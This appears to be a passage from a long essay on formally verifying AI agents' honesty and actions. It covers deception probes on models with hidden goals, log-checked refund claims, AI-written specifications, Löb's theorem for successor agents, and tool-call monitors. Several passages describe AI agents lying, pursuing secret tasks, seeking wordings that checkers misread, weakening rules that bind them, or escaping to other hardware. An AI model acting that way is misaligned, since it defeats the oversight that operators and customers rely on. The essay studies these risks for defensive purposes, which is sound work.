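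They tested four detectors. One was an AI judge that reads the chain of thought, one used the probabilities the model gives to its answers to follow-up questions, and two were probes. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. When prompts told or encouraged models to lie, the three detectors that don't read the chain of thought had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the models trained to hide something, their scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The judge scored 0.82 on these models, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the deception.

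Cooney and colleagues also rechecked an earlier probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. After they corrected an error in how the code set the detection threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of lies. They conclude that such detectors can't yet support a claim like "this model does not have that goal, with 95% probability", though they might be useful alongside other tools in an audit.

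Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) reported much better results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts covering 28 kinds of situation, and their most flexible probe combines information from many words and several layers of the network. In one test, a model with a hidden goal and a model without it both deny having the goal in the same words, so nobody could tell which is lying from the answers alone. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

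The probes also did well on agents that carried out a secret task alongside their assigned one. After each step, the researchers add a question to the transcript, such as whether the agent did anything the user hadn't asked for. They then compare the probe's scores with "Yes" and "No" filled in as the agent's answer. On one set of tests, this method ranked harmful steps above innocent ones 98.7% of the time. The best AI monitor that reads only the agent's actions did so 97.7% of the time and cost far more to run.

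These results make the belief rule look more practical than it did in mid-2026. But the researchers themselves gave the models their hidden goals, and most of the training data is artificial. Hollinsworth and colleagues also try to detect only statements that the model believes to be false, not intentions or misleading truths, so even a perfect version of their probe would pass "most refunds arrive within two days of approval".

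A probe can also score well overall but miss many deceptive runs when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false statements by agents that use tools. The probe ranked deceptive runs above innocent ones about 98% of the time. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold was set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral steps, and only 18.9% when it was set to give them on 1%.

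False alarms matter because most messages are honest. Suppose the refund agent sends 10,000 messages a day, ten of which are lies, and a probe performs as well as the one in the hidden-goal test. It would catch about nine of the lies and also flag about 300 honest messages. The probe would be useful as an alarm if people could review about 300 messages a day, but it would be a poor basis for blocking messages automatically.

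A probe's score isn't a proof, or even a bound on the probability of a lie, because its error rate comes from past tests. If developers train an agent until the probe stops flagging it, they may get an honest agent or one whose lies the probe can't detect. Cooney and colleagues see training models directly against detectors as an important next step in testing those detectors.

### Rules that a machine can check now

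For refunds, the shop can do without the agent's beliefs by requiring every factual claim to match a logged record:

Say(p) → Rec(p),

where Rec(p) means that the log contains p when the message goes out. This is the truth rule with the log in place of the world. It is also a safety property, so the gatekeeper can enforce it one message at a time.

In the simplest design, the agent only selects a refund and a status, such as "refund 4417, queued", and cannot write its own sentences about refunds. The gatekeeper looks up the refund, confirms the status and fills in a fixed sentence: "Our records at 14:05 show that your refund is queued." The payment company's system should write the log entries, and the agent must not be able to edit them, or it could change the record to match its claim.

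This rule blocks the lie and the joke, though losing the joke matters little. It doesn't prevent the honest mistake, but a sentence about what the records show is true even when the records are wrong, and it tells the customer where the information came from.

A misleading message can still get through if every statement in it matches the log. The gatekeeper can even confirm that most refunds arrive within two days by counting past ones. To prevent this, the shop could require every message to a customer with an open refund to end with the refund's current status and expected date. The customer who asked for a change of address would then learn that the refund is still in the queue. This requirement captures a small part of the candour rule, but it depends on a fixed list of facts instead of what the customer believes. A machine can check it easily, though some messages will be repetitive.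 An agent could still mislead customers about facts that aren't on the list, such as their right to compensation for the delay.

If the shop wants the agent to write freely, another program has to extract the claims from each message and compare them with the log. That program would probably be a language model, and it would become part of the trusted base. It could miss a claim that the agent only implied, and an agent trying to mislead customers could look for wordings that the program misreads.

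A log also doesn't record many of the things people want honest answers about. If the agent says it delayed a refund because the bank asked for more details, the log may show that the bank asked, but not that this was the agent's reason. Recommendations and forecasts raise the same difficulty. The hardest case is a question about the agent itself, such as whether it has a goal it hasn't disclosed. The shop can forbid the agent to answer such a question, but it has no record to check an answer against.

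## Who makes sure that the formal rule says what was meant?

Somebody has to write a formal rule such as "every claim about a refund must match the log", and no proof can show that the rule says what the shop meant. This used to be a minor worry, because proofs took so much work that few projects attempted them. The usual example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the seL4 proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines for each line of code.

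Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected language models to change these economics, because a proof checker catches their mistakes. Eleven months later, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wrote that AI had made formal verification mainstream, and that people now ask what is left that they can't prove. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that an AI system solved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems it tried, for a few hundred dollars each. The same trend had already led ARIA to drop its plan to train AI systems for this work.

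### Proofs for 123 libraries and a messaging protocol

The clearest evidence about software comes from Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Working with Theorem, a formal-methods company, Anthropic had its AI Claude prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs by fuzzing, which means running them on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

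Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. The researchers turned each test into a theorem that this same program exits normally for every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so testing could never cover them all. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

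A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. The proofs are therefore no shorter than seL4's, but they take much less effort to produce. They also establish less, since seL4's proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the libexpat library, and prepared fixes.

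The guarantee covers 239 entry points, not everything the libraries do. It assumes a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, running on a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), published a week later, presented a proof covering a complete run of one x86 program. Both projects verify compiled code, so their proofs don't depend on the compiler being correct. This matters because the software a proof relies on can contain errors. kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* describes how fuzzing a verified compression program revealed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the software on which the program ran.

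Anthropic's researchers had little work to do on their rule, because developers had already written the fuzz tests and nobody disputes that a library shouldn't crash. Google DeepMind had to do more when it verified the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that wrote specifications in Lean under human guidance, and a team of other agents that wrote the proofs. Lean's kernel had to check each proof against the approved specification. One property they proved is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages.

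The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor rules. Those 26,000 lines are only 0.4% of the length of the proofs but three times the length of seL4's code, and no proof shows that they capture what people mean by a secure conversation. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), a German news article, reports that the process took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1% of the code base. The proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

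In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), written for the verification company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus argue that now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is the specification and the model. For example, before proving anything about a queue that several programs share, someone has to decide whether the property is that items leave in the order they arrived or that no program ever blocks another, and whether the model should let the computer run out of memory. If an AI makes these choices and writes the proof, and nobody reviews the choices, the result can be a valid proof of the wrong thing.

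### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose the online shop's managers write, "A refund above £100 needs a manager's approval unless the item is faulty." Turning this into a formal rule takes several decisions.

1. The translator identifies the actions that the rule covers. Here it is paying a refund r, written Pay(r). The sentence leaves open whether store credit counts.
2. Each term needs a source of data. Amount(r) could come from the payment software, Appr(r) from a log that only managers can write to, and Faulty(i) from an inspection of item i.
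3. The approval needs a time and an object. It has to exist before the payment, and it has to be for this refund and this amount.
4. The exception needs a scope. "The item" presumably means the one the customer is being refunded for, written Item(r).
5. The translator also has to choose what happens when data is missing. If nobody has inspected the item, the cautious choice is to treat it as not faulty.

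A faithful translation is then

Pay(r) ∧ Amount(r) > 100 ∧ ¬Faulty(Item(r)) → Appr(r).

A faulty one reads the exception too widely:

Pay(r) ∧ Amount(r) > 100 ∧ (no item in Order(r) is faulty) → Appr(r).

For example, a customer orders a £300 coat and a £20 kettle. The kettle arrives broken, but the customer returns the coat, which is in perfect condition. The first formula requires approval for the coat's refund, while the second doesn't, because something in the order was faulty. The formulas give the same result for every single-item order, so a reviewer who tries only those will see no difference.

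Other mistakes are just as easy to make.

| Mistake | How it could arise | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule is trivially true | The formula applies to refunds marked "paid", but the software writes "PAID" | No refund ever meets the condition, so the rule blocks nothing |
| A case is missing | The formula looks at one payment at a time | The agent can pay £180 as two refunds of £90 |
| A term has the wrong data | Appr(r) reads a field that the agent fills in | The agent can approve its own refunds |

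A rule can also be too strict. If a limit meant as £100 is written as 100 and the software stores amounts in pence, every refund above £1 will need approval, and managers will notice quickly. They are less likely to notice a rule that is too lenient until money is missing. The policy languages in deployed gatekeepers make formulas easier to read, but someone still has to choose which field counts as approval.

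### How often language models get it wrong

One of the measurements Tolmach and Klaus collect comes from FaithformBench (2026), which gives AI translators deliberately wrong mathematical steps, such as "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. A faithful translation would be false and therefore unprovable. But one translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition can never hold and the false step becomes provable, for the same reason that the "paid" rule blocks nothing. All the specially trained translators in the study altered statements in this way, and those that were best at translating correct statements did it most.

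In another 2026 study, an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the agent's statements as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics. When language models wrote specifications for Verus, a tool for verifying programs, some specifications accepted wrong outputs and others rejected correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures.

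Translating a system into a model is no easier. In tests by the SysMoBench team, models written by frontier AI systems scored close to 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the code. Asked to model how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent, Claude essentially returned the textbook version from the appendix of the method's original paper. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. An AI that models the shop's refund system might likewise describe how such systems usually work.

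The best result is for programming problems. In a 2026 study summarized by ScienceToStartup, Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems, but the benchmark's own scoring, which compares each specification with a reference version, accepted only 81.3%. All these figures are probably too high for an agent's fundamental rules, because a term such as "harm" requires far more interpretation by the translator than a term from mathematics or programming.

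Tolmach and Klaus also note that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. An agent has an even stronger incentive to weaken a rule that restricts its own actions, so it shouldn't be the one to translate that rule into formal language.

### Checks on the rule itself

People who can't read logic can still judge specific cases. Suppose two translators working separately produce the two formulas about the coat. An SMT solver can search for a refund that one formula allows and the other blocks, and will return something like the coat and the kettle. The developers then ask a manager, in plain English, whether that refund should go out without approval. If the solver returns "unsat" instead, the formulas agree on every possible refund.

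This method finds only mistakes that the translators don't share. If both read "a refund" as a single payment, the solver will confirm that their formulas are equivalent, and the agent can still split a £180 refund into two payments. Shared mistakes seem likely when both translators are copies of the same model, or when the original sentence omits the case. The comparison can also produce many differences to sort through. In the study of programming problems, about one specification in six was arguably valid but failed the comparison with the reference version.

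Other tests need only one formula. The developers can use the solver to search for a refund that the rule would block. If none exists, the rule is trivially true. This test catches both "PAID" and 3ˣ = 5. They can also run the formula on last year's refunds and look at each case where a manager decided differently, or try to prove consequences that ought to hold, such as that raising the amount never removes the need for approval.

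DeepMind tested its Signal specification by putting two old bugs, long since fixed, back into an isolated copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a checked proof that the altered version was insecure, which it couldn't have done if the specification were too weak to exclude those bugs. Two bugs are a small sample, but the shop could run the same test with every past fraud it knows about.

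Tolmach and Klaus suggest checking the model by running it and the real program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. They prefer to have a fixed program do the translation rather than a language model, because correcting a translation rule in the program also corrects every later output.

People still have to read the formula. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes setting English theorems next to their Lean versions, which made the review much easier. Succinct's engineers found the trusted definitions harder to write than the proofs. The exercise also exposed an error in the English, which claimed a slightly stronger privacy guarantee for one protocol than the protocol provides. Translating a rule can therefore improve the original, if somebody reports the problem instead of quietly fixing it.

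Having two programs apply the same formula is a much weaker check. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) contains 200 pairs of test scenarios for AI agents, with written policies and a program that decides whether an action violates them. A second, separately written program agreed with the expected result in all 1,200 cases. Zhu points out that this shows only that the programs are consistent with the same authored specifications, not that those specifications mean what they should. No human reviewer had confirmed the policies' meaning. If the shop's rule mistakenly allows a refund for a coat because a kettle is broken, every verifier that applies the rule correctly will approve that refund.

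### Leaving the rule in ordinary language

All of these mistakes come from translating rules into formal ones, and some legal scholars would skip that step. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially in government, should obey a broad set of existing laws as written. Earlier scholars mostly imagined engineers coding a few fixed rules into a computer, because they assumed computers couldn't interpret open-ended legal language. The article argues that AI models can already reason about legal texts with some reliability, and that future agents could also keep up with changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases.

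Such an agent would refuse illegal orders, even from its owner. The article contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever the benefit to its owner is worth the risk. A henchman may still obey most laws, just as a drug smuggler might keep to the speed limit.

A good language model would probably apply the shop's rule better than either formula. It would treat a broken kettle as unrelated to the coat, and two £90 refunds for the same item as a likely way around the limit, even without a clause about splitting. But nobody can prove that it will. Its interpretation might change from one day to the next, or a customer's persuasive story might change its decision. At best, the shop would have an error rate from past cases, which may not hold for an agent that searches for wordings the model misjudges.

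A formal rule comes with a proof that holds relative to the model, but any gap in the formula is present every time the rule is applied, so an agent that finds the gap can exploit it repeatedly.

The approaches also handle legal doubt differently. *Law-Following AI* would let agents sometimes take an action that they judge may be illegal. A gatekeeper that needs a proof has to refuse whenever the law is unclear. That would stop a lot of ordinary business, since lawyers often can't be certain either.

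The article suggests that people should have to demonstrate that an agent follows the law before deploying it in some high-stakes settings. Today that would presumably mean testing the agent, and a henchman would pass if it expected to be caught breaking the law.

The shop could use both checks, so that the gatekeeper pays a refund only if the formula allows it and a language model finds no conflict with the English sentence. Extra refusals can't break a safety property, so the proof about the formula still holds, provided the agent can always wait. When the two checks give different results, a manager decides the case, and the developers learn where the formula is wrong.

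### Who may write the rules

In the shop, the managers have the authority to set the rule, so they can also settle what it means. For rules that bind everybody's agents, the law has an advantage over a list drawn up by a company or a group of researchers. *Law-Following AI* argues that laws are an especially attractive standard in a democracy because they are democratically enacted. Someone still has to choose which laws agents should follow. The article leaves that choice open, though it suggests that central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law matter most.

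A formal version of a law loses some of this legitimacy because the legislature voted only for the original words. An engineer who decides which database field counts as "faulty" is settling a question that would otherwise go to a court. The problem remains if the law is left in English, because the company that trains the model then influences how agents read it in millions of cases that no judge will see.

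One reasonable arrangement would be to keep the written rule authoritative and publish the formula as an interpretation of it. Anyone affected could then challenge the formula with a counterexample. A customer whom the agent wrongly refused a refund would only have to show that the written rule entitled them to the money, without needing to understand the logic.

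## Do undecidability and incompleteness rule the scheme out?

Undecidability and incompleteness don't rule the scheme out, because a gatekeeper can refuse any action that comes without a proof. But they mean the gatekeeper will sometimes refuse safe actions, and they make it hard for an agent to approve a successor.

### No verifier works for every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This question is called the halting problem, and similar reasoning applies to the refund cap. Suppose a verifier reads any agent's code and reports whether the agent will ever pay out more than £500 in a day. A programmer writes an agent that runs a copy of this verifier on the agent's own code and then does the opposite of what it reports. If the verifier reports that the agent keeps to the cap,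 the agent pays out £501, and otherwise it pays nothing. The verifier is therefore wrong about this agent or never gives an answer. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same construction against any general test of whether an AI is aligned.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether it is under 100 lines long.

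A program can be hard to verify even if it doesn't contain a copy of its verifier. For example, an agent could be programmed to search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and exceed the cap only if it finds one. The agent will never exceed the cap, but to establish that, a verifier would have to prove the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

Several papers conclude that nobody can verify advanced AI. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied these results to whether an AI would harm people and whether people could contain it. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses them to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. According to *On Controllability of AI* (2020), proving a system safe would be impossible even if somebody built a safe one. That can't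 be right for all systems, since a program that only prints "queued" provably never claims that a refund has been sent. For advanced AI, the paper relies heavily on experts' intuitions, and at one point in the same discussion it calls the question open.

### Refusing what has no proof

Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that always answers, never approves an unsafe program and never rejects a safe one. A gatekeeper can still meet the first two conditions if it is allowed to reject some safe programs. Programmers already accept this from compilers, many of which reject some programs that would have run without error.

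A gatekeeper's task is also easier, because it checks one action at a time and doesn't have to predict everything the agent will ever do. When the agent that contradicts its verifier requests a payment of £501, the gatekeeper compares the amount with the £500 limit and refuses.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) describes this as a sacrifice, because an AI that must supply proofs can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. This is true, but how much is lost depends on the rule. Almost nothing is lost with the refund cap, while "do no harm" might mean losing most of what makes an agent useful.

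Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no program can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next modification, and concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. This doesn't follow, because a proof about a particular self-modifying system may still be possible even though no method works for all of them. Suppose the refund agent rewrites its own code every night and deals with customers differently each day. If every payment still has to go through the gatekeeper, the induction argument proves that the cap holds every day.

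### Machines built to halt

Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems, and propose building systems from parts with proven properties. They also want every system to reach a final state within a limited number of steps. An ordinary neural network already does this, since it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. If the inputs are L bits long, one could run the network on all 2ᴸ of them and have a "judge" function accept or reject each output. This makes alignment decidable, but checking it would be hopelessly slow, because even a 100-character message has about 800 bits and therefore more than 10²⁴⁰ possible values.

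An agent may call its network in a loop that never ends, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the loop to stop. They argue that once halting is decidable, alignment and other properties are too.

This argument relies on checking every input, which works only if there is a limit on the length of the inputs or on the running time. (An agent that stops after a million steps can read at most a million symbols.) The counter provides such a limit. A guarantee that the agent will eventually halt is not enough. For example, an agent could receive a number n, run some other program for n steps, and exceed the cap if that program finishes in time. This agent halts on every input, but it will exceed the cap for some n exactly if the other program ever finishes, so deciding whether such agents are safe would solve the halting problem.

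Melo and colleagues also suggest reducing the agent's reward by a penalty that grows over time, so that the agent eventually gets more reward by stopping. This guarantees halting only if the agent pursues that reward, but the paper's starting point is that an AI may not pursue the objective its developers gave it.

Melo and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to have the judge check each output and replace any it rejects with one known to be acceptable. This gatekeeper with a fallback works without any analysis of the network. Only the judge has to halt, because if the agent hasn't proposed an action by a deadline, the gatekeeper can start the fallback. They accept that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

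Gumbau Mezquita objects that limiting AI to finite machines doesn't restore decidability. Exhaustive search can check a single finite system, but a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no program can decide whether a property holds across all possible finite systems. This matters little to the shop, which needs a proof only for its own system.

### Gödel's completeness and incompleteness theorems

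Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing. Omohundro has since claimed more broadly that any safety property that holds for a system has a formal proof. Gödel's better-known incompleteness theorem seems to contradict this broader claim.

In 1929 Gödel proved the completeness theorem for first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics. It covers only statements that hold in every structure satisfying the axioms. In 1931 he proved the incompleteness theorem, which applies to any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a program can list. For any such set, some statement about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms.

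The theorems are compatible because axioms for arithmetic never describe only the ordinary whole numbers. The axioms also hold in structures that contain all the ordinary numbers plus others larger than any of them. Some statements are true of the ordinary numbers but false in one of these structures, so the axioms can't prove them. Both theorems apply to Peano arithmetic, the usual first-order axioms for whole numbers, although Gumbau Mezquita assigns them to different logics.

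A safety property can be true but unprovable. Suppose an agent goes through every proof from a set of axioms S and exceeds the cap if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If S is consistent, the agent never exceeds the cap. But proving that it never will amounts to proving that S is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent S can't prove its own consistency. Stronger axioms could prove that S is consistent, but they couldn't prove their own consistency either.

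For a real computer that the axioms describe completely, Tegmark and Omohundro's claim is correct, though it doesn't need Gödel's theorem. One can follow every path the machine might take until the states repeat, and the record of this search is a proof. That proof may be far too long to write down, since a computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 2^8,000,000,000 possible states.

If a safety property about the world outside the machine has no proof, either it can really fail or the axioms leave out a fact that would rule the failure out, such as that the payment company never pays a refund twice. The counterexample an SMT solver finds often helps to tell which, because the shop can ask the payment company whether that case can happen.

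### An agent that builds its successor

Creating or modifying an agent is the hardest kind of action to approve. Suppose the shop's agent wants to replace itself with a faster version. The old agent takes an action only after proving from the axioms S that the action is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 that in general the old agent can't approve the new one, even though the new one would follow the same rule with the same axioms.

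The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □A mean "S proves A". Löb's theorem says that if S proves □A → A, then S proves A. In other words, S can prove "if A has a proof, then A is true" only when it can already prove A. This follows from Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose S proves □A → A but doesn't prove A.
2. Adding ¬A to S then causes no contradiction. Call the enlarged set of axioms T.
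3. T proves ¬A, and since it also proves □A → A, it proves ¬□A, which says that S doesn't prove A.
4. If S doesn't prove A, then T is consistent, and T can prove this too. T is therefore consistent and proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

The obstacle for the shop's agent takes four more steps:

1. To approve its successor, the old agent has to prove that everything the successor does will be safe.
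2. By reading the successor's code, it can prove that the successor takes an action b only if S proves that b is safe: Act(b) → □Safe(b).
3. It still has to get from □Safe(b) to Safe(b).
4. By Löb's theorem, S can prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b) only for actions that it can already prove safe.

The old agent would therefore have to prove in advance that each of the successor's actions is safe. This defeats the purpose of building a better agent, whose choices the old one usually can't predict.

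*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) shows that the same difficulty affects an assistant that only looks for proofs. If the assistant reports that it has proved A, the agent can conclude that A is provable (□A) but can't infer A, so it has to fetch the proof and check every line. This adds no work for a gatekeeper, which checks every certificate anyway, but it is a problem when a successor acts on its own.

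### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to let each agent approve only weaker successors. If the old agent's axioms are S plus □A → A for every statement A, it can prove that whatever S proves is true, so it can approve a successor that uses S. That successor can approve only agents with even weaker axioms, and an agent that starts ten levels up can have only ten generations of descendants. This might be acceptable for the refund cap, since even weak axioms can handle addition, but it would be a poor basis for agents that are supposed to keep improving.

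Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed endless sequences of agents that never fall below a chosen strength. Weaver calls these constructions clever but nonstandard and proposes another, also nonstandard, that adds the notion of an "assertible" statement, meaning roughly one with a perfect justification. Every agent in the sequence uses the same axioms, and these prove that all their own theorems are assertible. However, an agent no longer proves that its action will achieve the goal, only that this is assertible, or assertibly assertible, and so on for an unspecified number of layers. The axioms contain no general rule for getting from "assertible" to "true".

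*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to self-referring sentences and three assumptions about belief:

- The agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs.
- If it believes something, it also believes that it believes it.
- It believes everything that its logic proves.

The paper presents two logics that avoid the obstacle. A logic avoids the theorem itself only if it weakens one of these assumptions or restricts what an agent can say about its own reasoning.

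Another approach replaces proofs with probabilities, to which Löb's theorem doesn't apply. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes more. If these probabilities were market prices, no efficient trading strategy could exploit them indefinitely. The program also learns to rely on its later probabilities, so if it learns that it will later assign a statement a probability of 90%, it assigns about 90% now. However, these guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the program is far too slow for practical use. A gatekeeper that relied on it would also have to accept a probability of safety instead of a proof.

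Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch theorems about agents that maximize expected utility. One shows that, under certain assumptions, an agent that makes its decisions one at a time never strictly prefers to modify itself. The theorem has to assume that the agent's separate decisions fit together, because otherwise the agent can fail in simple games. Suppose an agent chooses a button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased, and gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to choose red the other time, it will choose red this time too, so it might gain by modifying itself. Demski and colleagues call their assumption "bold and unjustifiable". Even with that assumption, the theorem shows only that the agent has no reason to change, so an agent with a harmful goal would keep that goal.

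The simplest approach is to have a fixed external gatekeeper check every successor's actions. The old agent then doesn't have to approve the new one's reasoning, because the induction argument holds whichever agent proposes the payments. Löb's theorem still prevents S from proving that everything it proves is true, but people can decide to trust S without such a proof, as mathematicians do with their own axioms.

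This has drawbacks too. Before the gatekeeper lets an agent create a successor, it needs a proof that the successor can't reach the bank any other way, for example with copied passwords or from a rented computer. The gatekeeper can't control a successor that escapes to somebody else's hardware, which is one reason Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful hardware everywhere to run only code that comes with a proof. The agents also can't be free to improve the gatekeeper, so people have to approve changes to its rule, world model and axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro propose "provable meta-contracts" for this, which set formal conditions, such as a voting procedure, for changing other contracts.

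Gumbau Mezquita argues that supervision can't ultimately work, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI and so needs its own supervisor. This argument doesn't apply to a gatekeeper that only has to add up refunds. The objection is stronger for a rule such as "never manipulate anyone", where judging a message may take as much intelligence as writing it.

### Proofs that exist but are too hard to find

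In practice, most refusals will probably occur because any proof would take too long to find, rather than because of undecidability or incompleteness. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, where a program could in principle compute the correct verdict for every position, but there are about 10⁴⁴ positions.

Dividing a proof into parts can greatly reduce the search needed to find it. If finding a proof takes 2⁴⁰ attempts, or about a trillion, and it splits into two halves that each take 2²⁰, the total falls to about two million. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to be good at finding such divisions. Better provers and faster computers can keep making more proofs practical, as they already have for software, but they can't remove the limits set by undecidability and incompleteness.

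Sometimes a proof is too long to write out, but there is a short proof that it exists. Weaver points out that people could program an agent to accept a proof of □A, the statement that A is provable in S, wherever it would accept a proof of A. This adds little risk for a gatekeeper, since anyone who relies on S already assumes that what it proves is true. But it doesn't cover every case, because S might prove that each refund in an endless series has a proof of safety, yet be unable to prove that all of them are safe.

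A gatekeeper with a deadline often can't distinguish these limits. If the prover finds nothing within ten seconds, the action may be unsafe, the axioms may be too weak, or the proof may need more time. No program can always determine which, because that would solve the halting problem for the proof search. The gatekeeper has to refuse in all three cases, but its developers can review the refusals later and decide whether to add facts to the model, allow more time or leave the action blocked.

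## What do working systems prove about the actions of AI agents?

The systems built so far prove that an agent's tool calls obey rules about permissions, the order of steps, data flow and spending, but none proves that an action is harmless or honest. A tool call is a language model's request to another program, for example to look up a booking or make a payment. It has a fixed format, so a verifier can often check it without interpreting ordinary language.

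In the survey by Dantas and colleagues, 15 of the 38 studies check a plan before the agent acts, eight check actions during the run, and six analyse the run afterwards. Checking a plan beforehand can cover every step, but most agents plan as they go. Checking each action during the run works for those agents but can't account for later steps. The survey found no approach that was sound, scalable and useful at once. Soteria, a newer system, combines checks before and during the run.

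### One cancellation, from plan to verdict

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, use the example of a customer who asks an airline's agent to cancel reservation RES123. The airline has a rule that the agent may cancel only within 24 hours of the booking. Another rule requires the agent to check first that the customer hasn't already flown any part of the trip. In slightly simplified notation, the second rule is

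∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id ∧ c′.result = true.

For every call c that cancels a reservation, there must be an earlier call c′ that checked the same reservation and returned "true".

1. A language model writes a plan as a short program. Its first version looks up the reservation, works out how many hours have passed since the booking, and cancels if the answer is 24 or less.
2. Soteria turns the plan into proof obligations for Dafny, an automated program verifier. The encoding keeps a log of the calls on each path through the plan. On the path that ends in a cancellation, the log contains no flown check, so the proof fails.
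3. The model receives the error and adds the missing check. It can retry up to eight times.
4. Dafny also proves that every call meets the tool's own conditions, such as a valid reservation number, and that the plan can't get stuck. The plan has a branch for 24 hours or less and another for more than 24, so one of them always applies.
5. An agent then carries out the plan. Suppose it skips the flown check and tries to cancel at once. A monitor adds the proposed call to the log of calls already made, finds that the rule would fail, and blocks the call.
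6. The agent can see from the plan that the flown check comes next. It makes the check, gets "true", and proposes the cancellation again. This time the monitor lets it through.

The monitor enforces the rules even if the plan is wrong. If the retries run out, Soteria goes ahead with the best partly verified plan and relies on the monitor for the rest. It also stops the run if a tool returns something that contradicts the tool's formal description, because the proof depends on that description being correct. But if the airline's database wrongly reports that nobody has flown, the answer still fits the description, so the cancellation goes through.

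### What the plan adds

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks from an airline benchmark, a retail benchmark and Toolathlon, a set of longer computer tasks such as managing files and editing documents. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models.

| Benchmark | Completed, no guardrail | Completed without breaking a rule, no guardrail | Completed without breaking a rule, Soteria | Cost per task, without and with Soteria |
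| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32, $0.80 |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37, $0.64 |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97, $0.43 |

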